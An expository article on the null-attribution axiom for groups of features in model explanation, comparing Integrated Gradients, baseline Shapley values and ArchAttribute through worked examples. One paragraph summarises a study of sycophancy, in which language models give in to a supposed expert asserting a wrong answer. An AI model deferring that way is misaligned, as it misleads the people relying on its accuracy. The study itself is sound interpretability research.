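# The null-attribution axiom for groups of features: when a changed group may receive zero credit for a change in output

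## Scores, baselines and groups of features

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the model's input features. A bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice may have to say how much the applicant's income and missed payments each contributed. A doctor may want to know which part of an eye scan raised the predicted severity of a disease. Researchers judge attribution methods partly by axioms, which are properties that a method either has or lacks, whatever model it explains. Under the null-attribution axiom, if two inputs differ only in one group of features and the model's output changes between them, the group's score must not be zero.

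The model is a function $f$ that takes a list of $n$ numbers, called features, and returns one number. A classifier has one output for each class, so the analyst picks a class and explains its output. The analyst explains the output at an input $x$ by comparing $x$ with a second point, the baseline $x'$. The difference $f(x) - f(x')$ is the output change. An attribution method splits this change into one score for each feature, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

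A group $S$ is a set of features that the analyst wants to treat together. By default, its score is the signed sum of its members' scores. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) first obtains group scores the same way from the two methods defined below.

In *Integrated Directional Gradients*, Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) work through the example of a one-line film review, "Frenetic but not really funny", which their classifier labels negative. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the classifier's score for "negative" is 0.9 on this review and 0.5 on a blank text, so the output change is 0.4. A method might give "not" a score of 0.45, "really" 0.05 and "funny" −0.2, since "funny" alone is evidence against a negative label. These add up to a score of 0.3 for the group "not really funny", and the remaining 0.1 goes to the rest of the review.

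Credit requires a baseline because it depends on a comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that when people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. For a model, the baseline represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for images. For text, they set the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents pieces of text, to zero. They concede that a zero embedding does not correspond to any actual text, but argue that it is reasonable because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

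*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes that defence, arguing that models which generate text one token at a time never learned to treat a zero embedding as an absence of information. Its own model learned to fill in masked positions during training, so the paper uses the mask placeholder's embedding instead. That seems the better stand-in where it exists, but most language models have no such placeholder.

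The baseline can also be something other than a blank input, such as the same loan application with a clean payment record, or the same review with only one phrase masked out. The null-attribution axiom applies to pairs like these, where the input and the baseline differ only in one group of features.

### Two ways to divide the output change

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves from the baseline to the input along a straight line. All the features travel at once, each at its own constant speed. At every point on the line, the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small movement of that feature alone. The method averages this response over the line and multiplies it by the distance the feature travels:

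$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A path method is any method that credits features in this way, along this route or another between the two points.

The baseline Shapley value adapts a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sets out the version for models with a baseline. Starting at $x'$, the features switch one at a time, in some order, from their baseline values to their input values. Each feature gets the change in output, possibly zero, that results from its switch. Its baseline Shapley value is the average of these changes over all $n!$ orders.

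Many orders share the same set of earlier features, so the average has a shorter form. Write $v(T)$ for the model's output when the features in a set $T$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $T$ come before feature $i$.

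The simplest case with an interaction between features is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, but changing either feature alone would leave it at 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this as a running example.

For Integrated Gradients, the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. The straight line passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so the derivative there is $\alpha$, and the score of $x_1$ is $(1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$. By symmetry, the score of $x_2$ is also 1/2.

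The baseline Shapley value averages each feature's credit over the two orders in which the features can be switched. If $x_1$ is switched first, the output goes from $f(0,0)=0$ to $f(1,0)=0$, so $x_1$ gets 0. Switching $x_2$ then raises the output to 1, so $x_2$ gets 1. In the opposite order $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1, so each feature's average is 1/2.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree on any product of distinct features, and therefore on any weighted sum of such products. They expand the integrand of Integrated Gradients into terms of the form $\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}$. The integral of such a term from 0 to 1 is $k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$, which is the weight the Shapley formula gives to sets of size $k$.

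The two methods no longer agree once a feature is raised to a power. Take $f = x_1x_2^2$ between the same two points. The baseline Shapley value is still 1/2 for each feature, since the calculation uses only the end values 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients also depends on the curvature along the line. The partial derivatives there are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, so the scores are 1/3 and 2/3. Neither result is an error; the methods use different rules to divide the same output change of 1.

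In practice, the choice often depends on the model. Integrated Gradients needs derivatives, so it doesn't work for models built from decision trees, and for this reason Feng and colleagues recommend the baseline Shapley value for tabular data. But the number of feature combinations in the Shapley formula doubles with every added feature. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which makes too many combinations to enumerate.

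Both methods obey three rules that matter for the axiom. Completeness requires the scores of all features to add up to the change in output. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the model does not depend on at all. The unchanged-feature rule requires a score of zero for any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline.

A dummy feature never affects the model's output, whereas an unchanged feature may affect it greatly but has the same value in the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this by moving the baseline of the product example to $(1,0)$. Now $x_1$ equals 1 in both the baseline and the input, so Integrated Gradients gives it 0 and gives $x_2$ the whole output change of 1, although the model still depends on $x_1$ as before. The factor $x_1 - x'_1$ in the Integrated Gradients formula is now zero, and in the Shapley calculation,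 switching $x_1$ replaces a 1 with a 1.

### A zero that the feature did not earn

A zero for an unchanged feature is harmless. The zero that worried Sundararajan and colleagues was one that went to a feature which had plainly done something. A natural way to score features is to take the gradient of the output at the input, sometimes multiplied by the feature's value. In a linear model this works well, because the gradient is just the list of coefficients. Their counterexample for other models has a single feature:

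$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must be responsible for the whole rise. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a method that uses only this gradient gives the feature a score of 0.

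Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because it integrates the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The path from 0 to 2 consists of the points $2\alpha$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the entire output change. The baseline Shapley value is also 1, because a single feature has only one ordering, and switching it from 0 to 2 produces the entire change.

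The gradient correctly measures the effect of a small further change in $x$ at the input, which is zero. It is a mistake to read it as a share of the change between 0 and 2.

Flat stretches of this kind are also common. When a classifier's probability for a class is already close to 1, more evidence can barely raise it, no matter how much the existing evidence contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients pick out irrelevant parts of real images for this reason. They find the same defect in two other techniques of the time, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, which pass credit backwards through a ReLU only if it is active at the input.

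The axiom Sensitivity(a) requires a feature to get a non-zero score when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The null-attribution axiom extends this requirement to groups of features.

### Why analysts score groups

A model's individual features are often too small to mean anything to a reader. The classifier in the film-review example splits the word "Frenetic" into three tokens, "Fre", "net" and "ic", and represents each token by 768 numbers. This one word therefore has 2,304 features, and few people would find the score of a single feature useful.

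*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods on models that read document pages, where the text and the page image together come to hundreds of thousands of features. It groups the text features into words and the pixels into patches to make the results easier to read, to save computation, and to compare methods that score whole patches from the start fairly with methods that score every number separately. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, scaled down for larger groups. For example, the sum for a three-token word is divided by three. The scaled scores no longer add up to the output change, so they do not satisfy completeness. The scaling does not affect whether a group gets zero, because a non-zero sum divided by three is still non-zero.

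Phrases are a problem because their words mean something different together than they do separately. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses a long film review whose negative sentiment depends on the words "very little positive". A method that highlights only "positive" misleads the reader, even though the word is relevant.

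Regions of an image raise a similar issue. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the rims of the lesions got positive scores and the interiors got negative ones. A doctor who asks about a lesion wants one score for the whole lesion, but the rim and interior partly cancel when their signed scores are added.

In tables of data, columns are usually grouped because they record nearly the same thing. A credit file may count payments overdue by less than three months in one column and those overdue by more than three months in another, and Chen and colleagues treat such columns as one natural group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, observe that when features depend strongly on one another, their joint contribution is spread over many small scores and is easy to overlook. They suggest grouping columns by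 what they describe or by how closely they vary together. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) makes the same case for synonyms in text and for sensors that track each other. Both works score such a group directly as a unit, which can give a different result from adding up separate scores.

When a group's score is a sum, the rule for adding can decide whether the group gets zero. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models give in to a supposed expert who asserts a wrong answer. It computes Integrated Gradients for the answer the model chose and sums the scores within each token. It then compares the part of the prompt about the expert with the part that holds the question, counting negative token scores as zero. In 29 of 30 configurations, the expert's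 part had a larger average share when the model gave in than when it resisted. Counting only positive scores suits the paper's purpose, which is to find what pushed the model towards its answer. But it also gives a score of exactly zero to a block of text whose tokens all push the output down, however far the output falls, while a signed sum would give that block a negative score.

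## What the axiom says about a group

The null-attribution axiom compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that has the same values on every feature outside a group $S$. Write $x_S$ for the part of $x$ inside the group, $x_{-S}$ for the part outside it, and $\phi(S)$ for the group's score. An attribution method satisfies the axiom if, for every model $f$, every group $S$ and every pair of points,

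$$x_{-S} = x'_{-S} \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \neq f(x') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi(S) \neq 0.$$

Suppose a loan application differs from its baseline only in the two columns that count missed payments, and the model puts the risk of default at 0.30 for the application and 0.10 for the baseline. The two columns together must get a nonzero score.

By the contrapositive, if two points differ only in the group and a method that satisfies the axiom gives the group a score of zero, then the outputs at those points are equal. This may not hold for other pairs of points.

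The axiom covers every model and every pair of points, so one counterexample shows that a method violates it. Sundararajan and colleagues gave one for the plain gradient, using a network with a single feature.

Sensitivity(a) applies when the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps that restriction and proves the axiom only for the "direct" component of a feature's score. The unchanged features stay fixed along the straight line from baseline to input, so this component equals the ordinary Integrated Gradients score. The proof does not cover the full score, which could be zero if another component cancels the direct one.

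*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes sensitivity as requiring a non-zero score for "the feature that changed" when the outputs differ, but it omits the condition that only one feature changed. With an empty text as the baseline, every word changes, so a reader could wrongly conclude that every word needs a non-zero score. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, both features change and the output rises by 1, but $x_2$ has no effect on the model and should get zero.

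### Non-zero, exclusive and exact credit

Papers attach the name Sensitivity(a) to demands of different strength. When only the group differs and the output changes, a method might guarantee any of the following:

- non-zero credit: the group's score is not zero;
- exclusive credit: every feature outside the group gets zero;
- exact credit: the group's score equals the output change $f(x) - f(x')$.

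The null-attribution axiom requires only that the credit be non-zero. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2024) instead word the single-feature axiom in terms of exclusive credit in *QUCE*, a method for explaining what would have to change for a model to reach a different decision. In their informal summary, when one feature differs and the prediction changes, "feature attribution should only be given to that one feature". Read literally, this allows that feature to receive zero. A method that scored every feature zero would comply, because it would give no credit to any other feature.

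Duell and colleagues presumably mean that the feature does get credit, and they list completeness as a separate axiom. Exclusive credit and completeness together imply exact credit, because only the group's scores can then make up the total.

The loan example shows how much these demands differ. The output change is 0.20, and income is the same in the application and the baseline. A rule that splits the change equally between the group and an unchanged feature could give 0.10 to missed payments and 0.10 to income. This rule satisfies the null-attribution axiom, and its scores add up to the output change. But its credit is neither exclusive nor exact, and an applicant who read the scores would wrongly conclude that income had raised the estimated risk. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom and still give a poor explanation.

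A rule can also meet either the exclusivity or the exactness demand without meeting the other. Doubling every Integrated Gradients score would give missed payments 0.40 and income nothing, credit that is non-zero and exclusive but not exact. If missed payments got 0.20, income 0.05 and the applicant's age −0.05, the credit would be exact but not exclusive.

The doubled scores also show that a method can satisfy Sensitivity(a) without satisfying completeness. Sarpong and Commey offer the raw gradient as an example of such a method, but the ReLU counterexample of Sundararajan and colleagues proves that the raw gradient violates Sensitivity(a).

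The group can receive exact credit here because the two points differ only inside the group. Sensitivity-n has a confusingly similar name but is a much stricter requirement. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that a method satisfies it if, for any subset of $n$ features, their scores add up to the change in output from returning only those features to their baseline values. The features outside the subset may also differ from the baseline.

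The product $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, shows why a method cannot always satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$. Returning either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so for $n = 1$ each feature needs a score of 1. Returning both features also lowers it from 1 to 0, so for $n = 2$ the two scores must add up to 1. No pair of scores meets both conditions. Since no method satisfies Sensitivity-n exactly for all $n$, the image paper uses it to measure quality by computing how closely the summed scores correlate with the removal effects.

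### Switching the whole group at once

The simplest method that satisfies the axiom scores the group directly, without first scoring its members. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, call it ArchAttribute. It starts from the baseline, gives only the group its input values, and takes the resulting change in output as the score:

$$\phi(S) = f(x_S, x'_{-S}) - f(x').$$

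This is the group's insertion effect. The method needs one run of the model for each group and one for the baseline. It uses no derivatives, so it also works for decision trees.

Their example is the phrase "not very bad", with three blanks as the baseline. To score "very bad", the method compares the model's output on a blank followed by "very bad" with its output on the three blanks. Neither input contains "not", so the score reflects what "very bad" contributes without the negation. Tsang and colleagues call this separation from the context an "island effect".

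Their proof of Sensitivity(a) for sets of features takes two steps. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ only on $S$. Outside the group the baseline values are then also the input values, so the mixed point $(x_S, x'_{-S})$ is simply $x$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\phi(S) = f(x) - f(x'),$$

which is not zero, because the outputs differ.

The proof establishes exact credit, which is more than the axiom requires. It also shows that only features in $S$ receive credit. A feature outside $S$ has the same value in both points, so switching it alone leaves the baseline unchanged, and its insertion effect is zero.

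Tsang and colleagues also consider the group's removal effect, $f(x) - f(x'_S, x_{-S})$. If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the group, returning the group to its baseline values turns $x$ into $x'$, so the removal effect is again $f(x) - f(x')$. Insertion and removal therefore give the group the same score when an analyst compares two such points.

Switching the whole group together matters. Suppose an analyst applies the ArchAttribute formula to each feature separately and adds up the scores. These scores satisfy the original Sensitivity(a), because the proof above still holds when only one feature differs. But for the product $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, neither switch alone changes the output, so both scores and their sum are zero, although the output rises from 0 to 1. Scored as a pair, the features get $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$.

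A method can satisfy the axiom for every individual feature and still violate it for a group. The two features in the product interact because the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Tsang and colleagues prove completeness for ArchAttribute only when the groups do not overlap and features that interact are in the same group.

A measure of interaction would not be a good score for the group either. For two features, such a measure takes the output with both switched, subtracts the outputs with each switched alone, and adds the output at the baseline. With $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the same two points, this gives $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, although the output rises by 2. The zero correctly shows that the features don't interact, but using it as the pair's share of the credit would violate the axiom.

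Tsang and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that use interaction measures as attributions. In one of their film-review examples, the words "bad" and "awful" together lower the model's sentiment score, yet their interaction is positive because the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the drops each word causes alone.

### What the axiom leaves open

The axiom restricts only the group's total. A single member may get zero, even if the model depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output change of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. The baseline Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" which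 result to prefer. The null-attribution axiom doesn't favor either result, since the pair gets 1 in both.

The axiom also doesn't specify the size or sign of the group's score. If missed payments raised the estimated risk by 0.20, a score of −0.001 would satisfy the axiom.

The axiom applies only if every feature outside the group stays the same. Suppose the baseline application also has a higher income. The whole rise in estimated risk might then be due to income, and a zero for missed payments could be right. Even a one-cent difference in income means the axiom doesn't apply. A later section examines a broader axiom from Sikdar and colleagues, whose method scores phrases.

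The axiom also places no constraint on a group's credit if the two outputs are equal. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ leaves the output at 0. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of −1, so the group of both features gets zero, which the axiom allows.

But the axiom does not require a score of zero in such cases. Take the single-feature model $f(x) = x(2-x)$, whose output is 0 at both the baseline 0 and the input 2. The gradient at the input is −2, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives a score of −4. This score violates completeness, which requires it to equal the output change of zero, but it does not violate the null-attribution axiom.

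### Where the dummy axiom requires a zero

The dummy axiom, conversely, requires zero attribution for a group that the model does not depend on. ArchAttribute also satisfies this axiom, because if the model does not depend on $S$, then $f(x_S, x'_{-S}) = f(x')$, and the attribution, which is the difference between them, is zero.

The names of the two axioms are easy to confuse. Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy axiom Sensitivity(b), while *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) traces it to a 2004 paper by Friedman, under the name dummy or dummy-consistency. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call it just Sensitivity. A claim that a method satisfies "sensitivity" may therefore mean either that the method never assigns zero in certain cases or that it always assigns zero in certain others. Game theory also has a dummy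 axiom for coalitions, which Chen and colleagues apply to groups scored as one unit.

The dummy axiom and the null-attribution axiom never conflict. If the model does not depend on the group and only the group differs, the outputs must be equal, so the null-attribution axiom does not apply. The dummy axiom concerns the model's behaviour everywhere, while the null-attribution axiom concerns its outputs at two points. Many cases fall under neither axiom. The table also includes the unchanged-feature rule, which applies when the group has the same values at both points.

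| Input and baseline differ | Output changes | Model depends on the group | A zero for the group is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only in the group | yes | yes | forbidden by the null-attribution axiom | $x_1x_2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, group $\{1,2\}$ |
| only in the group | no | yes | allowed | $x_1 - x_2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, group $\{1,2\}$ |
| inside and outside the group | yes or no | yes | allowed | $\min(x_1,x_2)$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, group $\{2\}$ |
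| only outside the group | yes or no | yes | required by the unchanged-feature rule | $x_1x_2$, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, group $\{1\}$ |
| anywhere | yes or no | no | required by the dummy axiom | $x_1$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, group $\{2\}$ |

"Allowed" means that none of these three rules decides the case by itself. A method that also satisfies completeness is more constrained. In the $x_1 - x_2$ example, completeness forces the group's score to be zero, because the group contains every feature and the output does not change.

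### Why being flat near the input is not enough

The dummy axiom gives a feature zero credit when the model never depends on it, which is hard to check. It is easy to check that the output stays flat when the feature moves a little, so an analyst might want to relax the axiom to require only this local evidence.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that this contradicts completeness. Their local version fixes a distance $\delta$. If changing a feature never affects the output within $\delta$ of some point, the feature must get zero credit at every input within $\delta$ of that point.

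The counterexample is a step function of two features that equals 1 if $x_1 \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\delta$ be 0.5, the baseline $(-1,-1)$ and the input $(1,1)$. Every point within 0.5 of the input has $x_1 \geq 0.5$, so the output is 1 at all of them. Neither feature affects the output in that neighbourhood, so the local rule gives both zero. But the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. The same argument works for any other $\delta$ if the input's $x_1$ is larger than $\delta$.

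The local rule also conflicts with the null-attribution axiom, even without assuming completeness. If we move the baseline to $(-1,1)$, only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input, and the output still rises from 0 to 1. The local rule requires zero attribution for $x_1$, which the null-attribution axiom forbids.

The local rule can also fail without a jump like the step function's. The continuous function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat around $x = 2$, so the rule wrongly gives its only feature zero credit, as the plain gradient does.

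Taimeskhanov and Garreau take the contradiction as a sign that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive. They add that completeness also contradicts the dummy axiom if the scores must add up to $f(x)$, with no baseline. A model that always outputs 5 depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom makes every score zero, and they cannot add up to 5. Of the axioms they discuss, they keep only linearity, which requires the scores for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of each model's scores. They then build up attributions from very simple functions.

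For a model of two features between 0 and 1, one result of their construction gives $x_1$ the average output over all values of $x_2$, with $x_1$ held at its input value. This score can violate the null-attribution axiom. Let $f = x_1(2x_2 - 1)$, and compare the input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,1)$. Only $x_1$ differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Yet the score of $x_1$ at the input is

$$\int_0^1 (2y - 1)\,dy = 0.$$

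The method uses no baseline, so it concerns the typical output at this value of $x_1$. It would be a poor choice for an analyst who wants to credit the change between two particular points.

The contradiction seems a better argument against the local rule than against completeness. The output near the input doesn't determine how it changed between the baseline and the input. A workable condition has to cover the whole box of points in which each feature lies between its baseline value and its input value. If changing a feature never affects the output inside this box, Integrated Gradients gives the feature zero because its straight-line path stays in the box, and the baseline Shapley value gives it zero because it uses only the corners. Both methods still satisfy completeness. The condition is also consistent with the null-attribution axiom, because if only such features differ, changing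 them one at a time from baseline to input stays inside the box and leaves the output unchanged.

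## Why a change confined to the group must be credited to it

ArchAttribute switches the whole group at once, so when only the group differs, the group's score equals the output change. Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value score the members separately, and some of those scores may be zero or negative. When only the group differs, the members' scores still add up to the output change because of completeness and the unchanged-feature rule.

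### A proof from two rules

Write $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$, and suppose that $x$ and $x'$ differ only on $S$. Completeness requires all the scores to add up to the output change:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i + \sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Every feature outside $S$ has the same value at both points, so the unchanged-feature rule makes each term of the second sum zero. That leaves

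$$\phi(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the outputs differ, the group's score is therefore not zero. The proof determines the group's total credit exactly, however the members share it. In the loan example, the two columns for missed payments might get 0.20 and 0, or 0.50 and −0.30, but their total must be 0.20.

The first equation also shows how a complete method can violate the axiom. Such a method gives a changed group zero credit only if the scores of the unchanged features add up to the whole output change.

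### Following the credit along a path

For path methods, the same result comes out of the calculus. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the path's position at time $t$, with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$. The method multiplies the output's response to feature $i$ by the speed at which that feature moves, and adds this up along the path:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

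On the straight line the speed is always $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula becomes that of Integrated Gradients.

By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

If $f$ is smooth enough along the path, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Completeness therefore holds for every such path between the two points.

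Suppose the path holds every feature outside $S$ fixed. Each of those features has speed $\gamma_j'(t)=0$ throughout, so its integral is zero, even if the output responds strongly to it. The group $S$ therefore receives credit for the whole output change.

A monotone path always meets this condition. If a feature starts and ends at the same value, it would have to reverse direction to return after any change, and no feature reverses direction on a monotone path.

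Take $f = x_1x_2 + x_3$, with baseline $(0,0,1)$ and input $(1,1,1)$. The output rises from 1 to 2, and only features 1 and 2 differ. The straight line passes through the points $(\alpha,\alpha,1)$, which gives

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,\qquad \phi_3 = (1-1)\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 0.$$

The output responds to $x_3$ with a slope of 1 at every point, but $x_3$ doesn't change. The group $\{1,2\}$ gets a credit of 1, the whole change in output.

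The path taken within a group can change how credit is split among its features without changing the group's total. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, considers the product $x_1x_2$ on a path that makes $n$ clockwise laps around the unit square and then takes the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Each lap shifts one unit of credit from feature 2 to feature 1, so the scores are $\tfrac12+n$ and $\tfrac12-n$. After a hundred laps, the individual scores are useless for understanding either feature, but they still sum to 1.

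### The Shapley value obeys both rules

The baseline Shapley value needs no derivatives, but it also satisfies completeness and the unchanged-feature rule. For each order of the features, we switch them one at a time from their values in $x'$ to their values in $x$, and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. When we add these credits, the intermediate outputs cancel, leaving $f(x)-f(x')$. Averaging over all orders doesn't change this total. An unchanged feature gets zero credit in every order because switching it leaves the input the same.

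In the example above, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as from Integrated Gradients.

For smooth models, the argument can also be made in terms of paths. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that each order of the features corresponds to a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. The Shapley value is the average over these $n!$ paths, which are all monotone.

The result depends on filling in the missing features with their baseline values. Some versions of the Shapley value instead compare the output with the average output and replace missing features with values predicted from the present ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show a problem with this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and in their data both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. For the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1/2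 above average. Knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so this version gives each feature 1/4, although the model ignores $x_2$. The proof from the two rules no longer applies if a feature can receive credit for what it reveals about another.

### Completeness is not enough

Neither rule is enough by itself. A method that scores every feature zero obeys the unchanged-feature rule but violates the axiom. So does the more plausible method of multiplying the gradient at the input by the difference $x_i - x'_i$. It scores an unchanged feature zero, but it also scores the only feature of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ zero when $x$ goes from 0 to 2, although the output rises from 0 to 1.

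Suppose a rule always gives feature 1 the entire output change and every other feature nothing. This rule satisfies completeness, since its scores add up to the output change for any model. Now let $f = x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(0,1)$. Only feature 2 changes and the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the rule gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

This contradicts the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, in which Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). They reason that when only one variable differs, completeness makes its attribution equal to the difference between the outputs. That holds only if the other variables get zero attribution, which completeness doesn't guarantee. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* supplies the missing step, which is that the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients gives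 unchanged features zero attribution. Monotone path methods in general do the same.

The error does not affect Integrated Gradients, which satisfies Sensitivity(a). It matters for anyone who designs a new method, proves that it satisfies completeness, and assumes that it therefore satisfies Sensitivity(a).

The rule that always credits feature 1 also breaks the dummy axiom, since it credits $x_1$ even for the model $f=x_2$, which doesn't depend on $x_1$. But completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity together still don't imply the null-attribution axiom. A path that takes a detour gives a counterexample.

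### A detour through an unchanged feature

Let $f = x_1(1-x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and only feature 1 differs. Instead of going straight to the input, the path goes by way of $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$:

| Stretch of the path | Feature that moves | Slope for that feature | Output | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ | 2, upwards | $-x_1 = 0$ | stays at 0 | 0 to feature 2 |
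| $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ | 1, upwards | $1-x_2 = 0$ | stays at 0 | 0 to feature 1 |
| $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ | 2, downwards | $-x_1 = -1$ | rises from 0 to 1 | 1 to feature 2 |

Feature 1, the only one that differs, gets 0. Feature 2, which has the same value in the baseline and the input, gets 1.

Suppose $x_1$ represents missed payments, $x_2$ represents a guarantor, and missed payments raise the estimated risk only if the loan has no guarantor. Neither the application nor its baseline has a guarantor. The detour adds a guarantor, then adds the missed payments when they cannot raise the estimated risk, and then removes the guarantor. The applicant would read that the lack of a guarantor raised the risk and that the missed payments made no difference.

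This method violates the null-attribution axiom, even though it satisfies other axioms. It satisfies completeness, as every path method does, and the dummy axiom, because a feature that the model doesn't depend on has slope zero everywhere. It also satisfies linearity if it uses the same path for every model, because the slopes of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their slopes.

### Friedman's theorem and the missing axiom

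A well-known theorem, which Friedman proved in 2004, seems to rule such detours out. It concerns cost sharing, the economics problem of dividing the cost of a joint project among the agents who make demands on it. The demands correspond to features and the cost to the output. Friedman showed that a way of dividing the cost satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

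Sundararajan and colleagues adapted this to machine learning. In their version, path methods are the only methods that satisfy those three axioms together with implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. They describe the paths as monotone in the text but omit that condition from the formal definition, so the definition includes the detour.

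*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* found a deeper problem in the assumptions of Friedman's theorem. The theorem assumes that zero demand is the baseline and costs nothing, that greater demands never reduce the cost, and that no agent's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall when a feature increases, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also admits methods that Friedman had excluded.

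The paper's counterexample applies the same detour to $f = x_1x_2$. On the first stretch, feature 2 rises from 0 to 1 while $x_1=0$, so neither feature gets credit. On the second, feature 1 rises from 0 to 1 while $x_2=1$ and gets 1. On the third, feature 2 falls from 1 to 0 while $x_1=1$ and gets −1. The output is 0 at both ends, so the scores of 1 and −1 satisfy completeness. No average of monotone path methods can produce these scores, because feature 2 never moves on a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and so gets 0.

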